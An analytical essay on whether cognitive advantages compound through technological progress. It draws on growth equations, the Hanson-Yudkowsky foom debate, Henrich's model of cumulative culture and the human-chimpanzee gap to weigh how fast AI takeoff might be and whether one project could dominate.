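# Whether a cognitive advantage compounds through technological progress, and what this implies for AI takeoff

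## The claim that a cognitive advantage compounds

A cognitive advantage is an edge in reasoning, learning or inventing, whether from thinking better, thinking faster or having more minds at work. Many writers on technology and AI have argued that such an edge compounds, because good thinkers invent good tools and those tools make later thinking and inventing more productive. A modest edge can then grow into a very large one. The argument matters most for AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AI companies already use AI to help build its successors. If the compounding is strong, takeoff could be quick, and whoever enters it first might leave people and rival AIs behind.

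The argument is that a person, group or AI system that thinks better than others makes more or better inventions. Whoever makes these inventions keeps them, so nobody has to make them again. Some of them, such as written notation, laboratories, computers and AI systems that write software, improve the ability to think and invent. The next round of invention then starts from a higher level, and the process repeats.

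Each step in this argument is an empirical claim that could be false. Groups forget what they have learned, and many inventions, such as a better mattress, don't help anyone invent the next thing. Even a tool that does help may not help enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next problem.

### Good's explosion

The best-known version of this claim comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once somebody built a machine that could design a better one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.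 Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's reconstruction of Good's reasoning, calls this the proportionality thesis. It could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. To illustrate diminishing returns, Chalmers imagines a 10 per cent gain that yields only 5 per cent in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after. If the gains keep halving, the total gain never exceeds about 21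 per cent, so there is no intelligence explosion even though every machine improves on its designer.

### Three claims under one word

The claim that an advantage "compounds" can mean three things. The first is that technology accumulates, so its level rises as people build on what earlier people found. The second is that its growth accelerates, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The third is that the leader's margin over everyone else grows. In a few sentences, Good moves from machines that improve on machines, to an explosion, to humans left far behind, as though these were a single idea.

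Good is not the only writer to make this claim. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists self-improving technology, accelerating change and intelligence explosion among the meanings that writers have given to "singularity". Writers often conflate these because they would probably occur together, though they need not.

### The growth equation

A single equation is enough to pull accumulation and acceleration apart:

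dA/dt = c × Aᵖ

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is its rate of improvement. The constant c sets the general pace. The exponent p measures how strongly the current level of technology affects further improvement. It reflects the net effect of earlier discoveries, which help later ones but also use up the easy ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the exponent r and applies the equation to the capability of AI systems, while Sandberg calls it φ and applies the equation to knowledge.

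At p = 0 existing technology gives no help at all, and A grows by the same amount every year. At p = 1, doubling A doubles the yearly improvement, which is growth at a constant percentage rate: exponential growth. Above 1, doubling A more than doubles the yearly improvement, so the percentage rate climbs and growth is superexponential. In general each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the one before it. Here is how that works out, in years, if the first doubling always takes ten:

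| p | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for a 32-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 310 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 14.1 | 20 | 28.3 | 40 | 112 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 7.1 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 19 |

Technology accumulates in every row but accelerates only in the last two, so evidence that people build on earlier work cannot show that p exceeds 1. The row for p = 0.5 is the most likely to mislead. The amount added each year keeps rising, and a person living through it might well describe progress as faster and faster, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

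In the last two rows, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, about 34 years at p = 1.5 and 20 years at p = 2. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Something outside the equation must take over before that date, much as exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Some growth theorists have excluded p above 1 altogether because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg objects that a model can fit well for a while without holding forever. That seems right, since we accept exponential growth as a model for bacteria even though the dish is finite.

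Growth can accelerate without reaching a singularity. Ord's counterexample replaces Aᵖ with A × log A. If A starts at 2 and first doubles in ten years, the next three doublings take 5.8, 4.2 and 3.2 years. The doubling times keep shrinking, but so slowly that their sum has no limit, so A remains finite at every date. The power law leaves out this middle case, which is a reason not to treat "p above 1" and "accelerating" as exact synonyms outside the equation.

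Two further cautions apply to any use of the equation. One is that growth can be fast without accelerating. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, note that replacing human researchers with AI could make progress much quicker even if it sped up no further from then on. In the equation that is a jump in c with p unchanged. Raise c tenfold at p = 0.5 and the 32-fold rise takes 11 years instead of 112, with every doubling still slower than the last. (Davidson and colleagues are willing to call such a jump an intelligence explosion. Other authors reserve the term for growth with a singularity.)

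The other caution is about how A is measured. Chalmers concedes that for nearly any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper against the singularity hypothesis points out that the transistor count of the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Yet exponential gains in hardware brought only linear gains in performance on chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Progress over that half-century looks roughly like p = 1 if A is transistor count and p = 0 if A is chess strength. Anyone who claims that "technology accelerates" therefore needs to name the quantity and explain why it matters.

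### What happens to the leader's margin

Suppose two groups follow the same equation with no contact between them, and one is a year behind. It stays exactly a year behind because it retraces the leader's path, but the leader's percentage lead can change, depending on p. At p = 1, with ten-year doublings, the leader is always about 7 per cent ahead. At p = 0.5 the lead shrinks from about 8 per cent at the start to under 2 per cent after a century. At p = 2 it grows from 10 per cent when the leader has doubled once to 20 per cent when it has doubled twice, and reaches 100 per cent one year before the singularity.

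Acceleration therefore widens the gap between isolated rivals. Ord lists this among the dangers of using AI to improve AI, since a rival only a few months behind could face a much larger gap in capability. But the result depends on the isolation. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks why the leading nation is not vastly ahead of the runner-up if knowledge brings increasing returns. His answer is that knowledge spreads between countries. China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year at the time and Australia's at about 3, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Progress can accelerate everywhere while the gaps between rivals stay small, provided that those behind can copy those ahead.

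The margin can also grow when neither side's rate of improvement rises. If two firms start level and one improves by 10 per cent a year while the other improves by 5 per cent, the first will be about ten times as advanced as the second after fifty years. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a modelling study from RAND, reaches a similar conclusion about rival economies with advanced AI. In its model, an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for lasting dominance. A leader can also pull away because wide use of its AI generates data for improving it, or because the profits pay for more hardware.

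### From tools to cognitive reinvestment

The dispute took its modern form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether AIs could improve themselves very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts. "Foom" is their slang for a sudden, very large increase in ability.

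Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to continue until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. The tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson attributed this to the fact that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users rather than from one clever group.

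Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was distinctive about AI. Engelbart's tools assisted brains that stayed the same, whereas an AI's output could become part of the AI itself. Hanson replied that AIs did not obviously have more cumulative advantage than human tool teams. One team's failure cannot settle the question either way, but it does show that people can use their tools to build better tools and still gain rather little.

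Yudkowsky's 2013 report framed the disagreement as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment: if an agent uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms for thought, how much additional thinking does it get back? Yudkowsky sketches three possible answers. In an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement takes exponentially more effort than the last and the process dies away. In an "intelligence combustion", AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth gradually speeds up with no single AI contributing much of it. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI improves itself far faster than the economy around it. The main argument for an explosion is that humans made all their gains from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their brains, whereas an AI could reinvest in making its own mind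 larger and faster.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and sustains itself if k is above 1. This threshold differs from the one for p, because a constant k above 1 gives steady doublings, which corresponds to p = 1. For the doublings to get shorter, k would have to rise or each round of the reaction would have to take less time. Even when k is fixed, the doubling time depends heavily on the length of a round. The first reactor, in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had produced the same k on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

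Yudkowsky's report contributed a quantity for both sides to disagree about, the returns on cognitive reinvestment, though he does not claim to have measured it. He collects growth curves of many shapes, including those for chess programs, chip factories and human evolution, and denies that any one law covers them.

### Takeoff speed and takeoff leadership

Takeoff speed is measured in calendar time, and estimates that use different start and end points can differ without conflicting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* measures from human-level AI to superintelligence and calls a takeoff fast if that takes minutes, hours or days. Tom Davidson and colleagues now consider so short a takeoff very unlikely, partly because training a new model takes about three months. Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy starts earlier, when AI could readily automate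 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, and ends at 100 per cent. The median estimate for that period is about three years. Davidson's best guess for the later period, from full automation to superintelligence, is under a year.

Whether there will be an intelligence explosion is a separate question from whether one project will pull far ahead of the rest. The online table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists Yudkowsky as expecting both. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects the explosion but not the dominant project. The table labels Hanson's scenario a "slow takeoff", although he has predicted a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, far faster than it has ever grown. Hanson does deny that one project would pull far ahead.

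## How knowledge accumulates in human groups

The claim that technology accumulates is the best supported of the three, and much of the evidence comes from anthropology. Human groups have cumulative culture, which is socially learned knowledge that improves over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Some groups have built up a great deal of it, and others have lost part of what they had. One influential explanation is that the difference depends mainly on how many people learn from one another and how well they copy, and less on individual cleverness. Critics dispute how much the number of people matters.

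### The ratchet and the collective brain

When the Khanty, a foraging people in Siberia, began to pull their sledges with snowmobiles, the traditional design could not withstand the strain. One person borrowed features from Russian horse-drawn sledges and built a sturdier hybrid. Relatives in other communities saw that it worked better and copied it, while trial and error continued. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues cite this case in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* as evidence that foragers copy what works. It also illustrates most of how knowledge accumulates. Somebody invents something, here by combining two existing designs, and other people compare results and copy the better version. Most copies are slightly worse than the original, but a few are better, through luck or experiment, and the next learners copy those.

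The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues called this accumulation the ratchet effect. A ratchet has a catch that stops it slipping back, and accurate social learning similarly preserves each improvement until somebody adds another. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* recounts their argument that humans are the only apes with such a ratchet.

Human groups can also lose knowledge. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) cites the Torres Islands, in the far north of Vanuatu. The islanders' ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century their descendants had only crude bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing. They had the materials for canoes and good reason to want them.

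If knowledge depends on a network of people who copy one another, then much invention comes from the network as a whole, which some researchers call a "collective brain". According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, an innovation depends on any one innovator about as little as a thought depends on any one neuron. Large advances typically come from lucky accidents and recombined ideas, and rarely from someone reasoning through a problem.

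A 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues shows that groups may need little understanding of a technology to improve it. People in chains of five took turns moving weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person had five attempts and saw the previous person's last two designs and their speeds. The wheels became faster along the chain, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would roll faster.

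### Henrich's model

Henrich's 2004 paper turns the ratchet into a calculation. Each person has some level of skill at, say, making nets. In every generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. The typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α, the copying loss. Learners also guess, misremember and experiment in different ways, so their results spread out, and β′ measures that spread. (Henrich writes plain β. The prime distinguishes it from the β for diminishing returns to research, which is an unrelated quantity.)

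The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Two of its properties matter here. The average lies 0.577β′ above the most common value, and the best of N people can be expected to lie β′ × ln N above the average. To get from one generation's average skill to the next, start at the average and go up by β′ × ln N to reach the best person. Then go down by α for the copying loss, and up by 0.577β′ because the average learner does a little better than the typical one. The result is:

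change in average skill = −α + β′(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, at ln N = α/β′ − 0.577. In any smaller group it declines. With α/β′ = 7 the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. A harder skill, with α/β′ = 9, needs about 4,550. Simulations in *Chapter 13 Demography*, part of an online textbook, put the two thresholds at about 639 and 4,806. The table gives the change in skill per generation, in units of β′:

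| Learners (N) | Easier skill (α/β′ = 7) | Harder skill (α/β′ = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| 616 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5,000 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| 50,000 | +4.4 | +2.4 |

If a group shrinks from 5,000 learners to 1,000 without its members becoming less intelligent, it keeps improving at the easier skill, but more slowly, and gradually loses the harder one.

When N is fixed, skill in the model rises by the same amount in every generation, so progress does not accelerate (p = 0 in the growth equation). Even this constant rate is optimistic, because advanced skills are usually harder to learn. In the tutorial *Model 9*, Alex Mesoudi suggests letting α rise along with average skill. Progress then stops once α reaches β′(0.577 + ln N), so making the group ten times larger raises the maximum sustainable α/β′ by only 2.3.

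Recombination could make population size matter more. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, though most pairs will be useless. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models populations that invent separately and then pool their inventions through migration. In that model, small changes in population have disproportionately large effects on the number of techniques and other cultural traits. Henrich's logarithmic relationship therefore depends on his assumptions, and the true relationship could be much steeper.

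### The Tasmanian dispute

Henrich built the model to explain an apparent loss of technology in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net. The archaeological record suggests that the loss was slow. Seven thousand years ago, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 at a site called Rocky Cape. Three thousand years later the ratio was 15 to 1, and soon afterwards the bone tools disappeared. Stone tools, which Henrich considers easier to learn to make, improved slightly over the same period. He estimates that about 4,000 Tasmanians would have supplied some 800 effective learners for a given skill.

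Other archaeologists had explained particular losses as sensible responses to a cold maritime climate. Henrich responds that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar climate, even further south, yet made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two tropical islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland and tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting technology among 23 foraging groups.

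Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject nearly all of this. They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making baskets, waterproof shelters and canoes, which were harder to make. A model in which the hardest skills disappear first does not explain this pattern. The two sides also disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich describes as crude rafts that women had to swim beside and pull.

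In their reply, Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian case for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. That is probably wise, since Henrich himself allows that the Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing technologies. Fishing is one example, because the fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from the guts of butchered seals. The claim that the lost skills were the hard ones also rests on judgement, because nobody has measured α for a bone point. Such measurements may be possible, since Henrich and colleagues report that Bell (2015) estimated both parameters from women in Tonga learning a difficult weaving technique. Bell found that the skill could plausibly decline if the instructors were not good enough.

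Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the best person. Foragers seem to learn mostly from their parents, and in simulations where people copy only their parents, or only the majority, population size has no effect on skill. Henrich had already answered the point about parents in his original paper. If learners copy the best person a fraction q of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in skill is q times as large but has the same sign, so the break-even population size stays the same. At q = 0.1, a group of 1,000 improves a tenth as fast, and the break-even size is still 616. Population size stops mattering only at q = 0, when skill does not accumulate at all.

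Some field evidence suggests that q is above zero. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but the same study reported that boys learned from great elephant hunters.

### Toolkits and population size

Islands make a better test than continents because the sea limits contact between groups. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies at around the time of early European contact. It counted the tools and scored their complexity by the number of working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored one, and a baited crab trap scored 16. Larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. Hawaii therefore had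 about 250 times as many people as Malekula and between five and six times as many kinds of tool.

However, Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two supported the population hypothesis. One was Kline and Boyd's. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had richer and more complex toolkits. In four of the six negative studies, the only factor that predicted toolkits was environmental risk, the danger that a food source will fail. Specialised tools help protect against that danger. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a later count in which more than two-thirds of tests failed to support the population hypothesis.

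Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the negative studies measured the wrong population. In the model, N is the number of people who share knowledge, which can be far larger than one band or village. One study treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and met for yearly rituals. Henrich and colleagues also checked the source of the population figures against a careful review of counts for 15 Californian groups, and only one figure matched. For example, the source listed 360 North Foothills Yokuts, while the review listed 3,900.

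These faults are serious enough that they could hide a real effect. But if a census cannot stand in for N, supporters of the theory need to measure contact between groups independently. Otherwise, they can explain away any negative result by saying that the groups were connected. The evidence for population size is most favourable among Pacific islanders and food producers, whose populations are easier to tell apart, and remains weak among mobile foragers.

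### Experiments on group size

Laboratory experiments can fix a group's size and control who learns from whom. In 2013, Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen people play a computer game in which they could make a simple arrowhead for a small reward or a complicated fishing net for a large one. Everyone began with demonstrations of both. Small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead. In 2014, Muthukrishna and colleagues taught image editing and knot tying along chains of learners. Learners with five people to copy retained more skill than those with one.

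Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, got the opposite result in an experiment where 543 students built paper planes. In each of eight generations, participants studied the planes of one, two or four predecessors and then built their own. The larger groups started ahead, because the best of four first planes usually flies further than a single one. But over the generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres with one predecessor and by only 0.22 metres with two, and it fell by 0.23 metres with four.

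The likely reason is that participants in the two earlier experiments could pick out the best performer and ignore everybody else, while Fay and colleagues made theirs look at every plane, good or bad. People still tended to copy the better planes, but they copied less accurately when they had more planes to remember. In Henrich's terms, α rose with N. A larger group helps if learners can find the best example and concentrate on it, but it can do harm if they have to sift through every example.

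How a group is connected also affects how much knowledge it accumulates. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple learning programs build virtual objects. Groups produced more complex objects than any isolated individual could in the same time, and large groups whose parts were only partially connected did best. This fits the idea of recombination, since people who all copy the same leader soon know the same things and have fewer different ideas to combine.

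### When accumulation began, and whether it is only human

Hominins were making stone tools about 3.3 million years ago, but clear evidence that they built on earlier techniques appears much later. Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make tools from across that period and compared them with a baseline of objects that need no cumulative culture, such as the tools of other primates and the efforts of untrained modern people. Early stone tools were mostly no more complex than the baseline, and the count rose clearly above it only about 600,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality* similarly dates the first cumulative culture to between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. People then were making tools with several components, such as spears with stone points, which are very hard to learn to make by watching alone.

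Hominins could evidently keep a technology for a very long time without improving it much. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in the dates of African sites from the Oldowan, an early toolmaking tradition, and found none long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the skill.

*The acheulean handaxe* notes that culture changed much faster after handaxes disappeared, between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. The reason is still uncertain. A permanent improvement in the brain is one possible cause, but it would not explain why many signs of modern behaviour appear at African sites by 70,000 to 90,000 years ago, vanish between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and then return. Falling and rising populations might explain this pattern, though the evidence for that is poor as well. Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates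 in which African populations were shrinking just as the new behaviour appeared.

Accumulation is not unique to humans either. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) concludes that some animal cultures also show cumulative change and accurate transmission. Humpback whales pass songs between groups, and the songs become more complex over time (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). One group of chimpanzees developed a new technique by combining what different animals had tried, and others then learned it by watching (*Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*). Morgan and Feldman think human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. Animal traditions affect a few activities, such as courtship and feeding, while human culture keeps spreading into new ones. If they are right, the existence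 of cumulative culture does not explain human dominance, and the range of activities in which culture can accumulate matters more.

### Individual ability, numbers and copying

Henrich's model assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so it is not evidence that ability is unimportant. In the model's terms, more able people might lose less when they copy, which lowers α, or come up with a wider range of results, which raises β′. For 1,000 learners and a skill with α/β′ = 7, either a 10 per cent cut in α or a 10 per cent rise in β′ more than doubles the rate of improvement. The group would need about 2,000 learners, twice as many, to get the same effect from numbers alone.

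One exceptional person makes much less difference. In a group of 300, the same skill declines by about 0.7 units of β′ per generation, so if a genius improves it by five units, the group is back where it started in about seven generations. Henrich uses this to explain why valuable skills might never reappear in the archaeological record, even if individuals reinvented them repeatedly.

Some evidence suggests that the human advantage lies more in copying than in general cleverness. In the early 2000s, Tomasello's team gave the same set of tests to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did better only at social learning, according to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*. Derex and Boyd, however, found that reasoning was important to their participants' innovations, so the two explanations are not entirely opposed. In the model, accurate copying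 preserves skill, but if β′ were zero, nobody would ever surpass the person they learned from. Progress is fastest when learners lose little and still try different things. Writing and teaching bring people closer to this combination, and exact copying could bring AI systems closer still.

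## What the gap between humans and chimpanzees implies for AI

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago. Human brains are now three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but their overall anatomy is much the same. Humans have since landed on the Moon, while wild chimpanzees show no sign of catching up and depend largely on human decisions for their survival. Many writers on AI see this as a precedent, reasoning that if a modest change in brains, over a short time by evolutionary standards, led to such a difference in power, a modest improvement in AI might do so too.

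How good a precedent the gap between humans and chimpanzees is for AI depends on how much of the gap comes from better brains and how much from the knowledge humans have accumulated with them.

### What brain growth suggests

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky looks at how the human brain grew, rather than treating the Moon landing as a measure of it. Humans also far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better, including through writing, and these advantages may explain part of the achievement.

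Brains grew over the course of human evolution, and Yudkowsky concludes that better neural design made additional brain tissue more valuable and that additional thinking kept improving survival and reproduction. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been worth little, a mutation that let the brain do the same work on 19 per cent would have led to smaller brains. Economists know a similar effect from lighting. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that their total spending on it rises. Brains also grew only about fourfold, which counts against the idea that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

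His other evidence is that the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, while the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about 1.8 million. If improvements had been getting much harder to find, the later step should have taken longer. This assumes the two steps were of similar size, which is hard to establish. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably intensified, in which case the returns on a given amount of selection may have been merely constant.

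He does think there is a limit to how far they could have fallen. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do it. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. One with an advantage a hundred times smaller has a 0.06 per cent chance and takes about 87,500 generations, or 1.75 million years at 20 years each. If the benefit of each mutation had fallen that low, brains would have almost stopped evolving.

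The weak point is that Yudkowsky draws a conclusion about cognition from these calculations, which concern fitness. A larger brain increases fitness more in an animal that has more to learn from others. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on cultural evolution and AI, explains brain growth as a response to language, technology and complex societies. If that is right, some of the returns that Yudkowsky attributes to better brain design came from the growth of culture.

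### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano objects that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that made humans powerful. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that a chimpanzee's life has little to do with designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but that evolution had no strong tendency to make. Once evolution happened to make them, technological ability rose sharply, though fitness may have risen smoothly. AI developers, by contrast, continually select for usefulness. If a simple change makes AI much more useful, they should adopt it early, while their systems are still weak, so progress should be smoother.

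The AI researcher Rohin Shah compares this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. The student's ability in algebra jumps, but only because they had been working on something else.

Yudkowsky replied that the human case is evidence about which designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. A fairly small number of genetic changes, useful at the time for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, turned out to be enough for nuclear engineering. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. AI developers could come across a similar change, and nothing guarantees that they will first find a version with a tenth of the impact.

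Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* breaks Christiano's argument into two assumptions. The first is that evolution overlooked simple changes that would have given chimpanzees much more culture, which Ngo gives a probability of about 50 per cent. The second is that developers will not overlook comparable changes to AI, which he gives about 30 per cent.

Evolution may have overlooked culture because it selects mainly among individuals. Language is no use to a lone speaker, and listeners risk being deceived. Ngo considers this slightly the likeliest explanation, at 45 per cent, and it supports Christiano. But he gives 40 per cent to the possibility that a little culture is simply not worth much until an animal's other abilities are nearly human. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill lasts about ten generations on average. At 95 per cent it lasts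 about twenty. Small improvements in accuracy then bring increasingly large benefits, and progress could be abrupt even under constant selection for culture. (The remaining 15 per cent goes to the possibility that culture needs complicated mental skills that are hard to evolve.)

Ngo points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave most of a network's details to an automatic training process they don't fully understand, so they could easily miss something important. If computing power kept growing before they discovered it, the discovery would bring a larger jump.

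Christiano's argument needs both assumptions. One commenter pointed out that if they are independent, Ngo's figures imply only a 15 per cent chance that both hold. Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because each additional layer of argument made him less confident that the debate was about the right thing. His caution seems sensible given how rough the numbers are. Shah also objected that the comparison depends on what developers select for, and that they need not be especially good at selecting for it. This is a fair point, but developers can only select for what they can measure, and a system's ability to build on its own discoveries over several months is much harder to measure than its score on an exam.

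### Whether accumulation can begin only once

Another reply is that the human leap was enormous but cannot happen again. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding attributes the leap to symbolic language and cumulative technology, and calls each a "zero-to-one" difference. For example, humanity went from no physics to theories that predict the motion of the planets very accurately. A greater intelligence could improve those predictions, but it could not repeat that first step. Vinding adds that most of the leap happened through culture, between early humans and modern ones, so it is little evidence of what a better brain achieves by itself.

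Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argues that a species that starts to accumulate culture soon leaves the others behind, but one that accumulates it only a little faster has no such advantage. He concludes that an AI slightly better than people at accumulating culture would be more like a brilliant professor, or a worker whom employers could easily copy, than like a new civilisation.

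Some animals also have cumulative culture, and hominin stone tools stayed simple for more than two million years, so a little accumulation evidently had little effect. This complicates Barnett's argument, because the important change seems to have been in the degree of accumulation, which AI might change again. It also complicates the original argument, because humans became powerful long after whatever changes occurred in their brains.

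Yudkowsky anticipated the threshold objection in 2013. He suggested that humans may have crossed the threshold for accumulating knowledge but could be 1 per cent of the way beyond it rather than 99 per cent. One reason to think so is that the returns after the printing press seem to have been larger than those from speech or writing. If the benefits came almost entirely from crossing the threshold, a better way to spread knowledge should have added little.

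He also gives an example that supports the other side, in which a hundred million beings each pass on 1 per cent of their work and a thousand others pass on all of theirs. By the simplest calculation, the larger group adds the work of a million beings to the common stock and the smaller group adds the work of a thousand, so perfect transmission would not make up for the difference in numbers. But the second group would add more if it had over a million members, and AI systems are easy to copy.

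Ngo's point about accuracy also counts against a single threshold. Raising accuracy from 95 to 99.9 per cent extends the average life of a skill from about 20 generations to about 1,000. These gains eventually run out, because once a group forgets almost nothing, its progress depends on how quickly it discovers new things.

### Intelligence without culture

The philosopher Levy (2016) argues in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* that people overrate intelligence because they misunderstand why humans have succeeded. In 1846 two well-equipped British ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic, and every member of the expedition died, although the local Netsilik Inuit considered the island rich in resources. About fifty years later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen survived two winters there because the Netsilik taught him how. No individual could have invented all the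 clothing, shelters and hunting methods that the Inuit had developed over generations. Levy concludes that an AI relying on processing power alone would lack this kind of accumulated knowledge, the main source of human success, and would probably not outcompete people intellectually.

A 1993 experiment supports the same conclusion. Researchers showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake held tines down, which let many of the sweets slip through. Chimpanzees tended to turn the rake over and use the flat edge, while the children copied the inefficient method. Levy infers that copying local practice has generally served humans better than working things out from scratch.

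*Limits to Learning* goes further and puts the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none". That is hard to believe, because no chimpanzee raised and taught by people has acquired anything close to a full human language. The ability to absorb culture is itself an ability of individual brains. The essay is more persuasive about data. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, surpassed centuries of human experience at Go within days, but it could generate as many practice games as it needed. For most real problems, an AI couldn't generate data so freely and would have to learn by trial and error, as people do.

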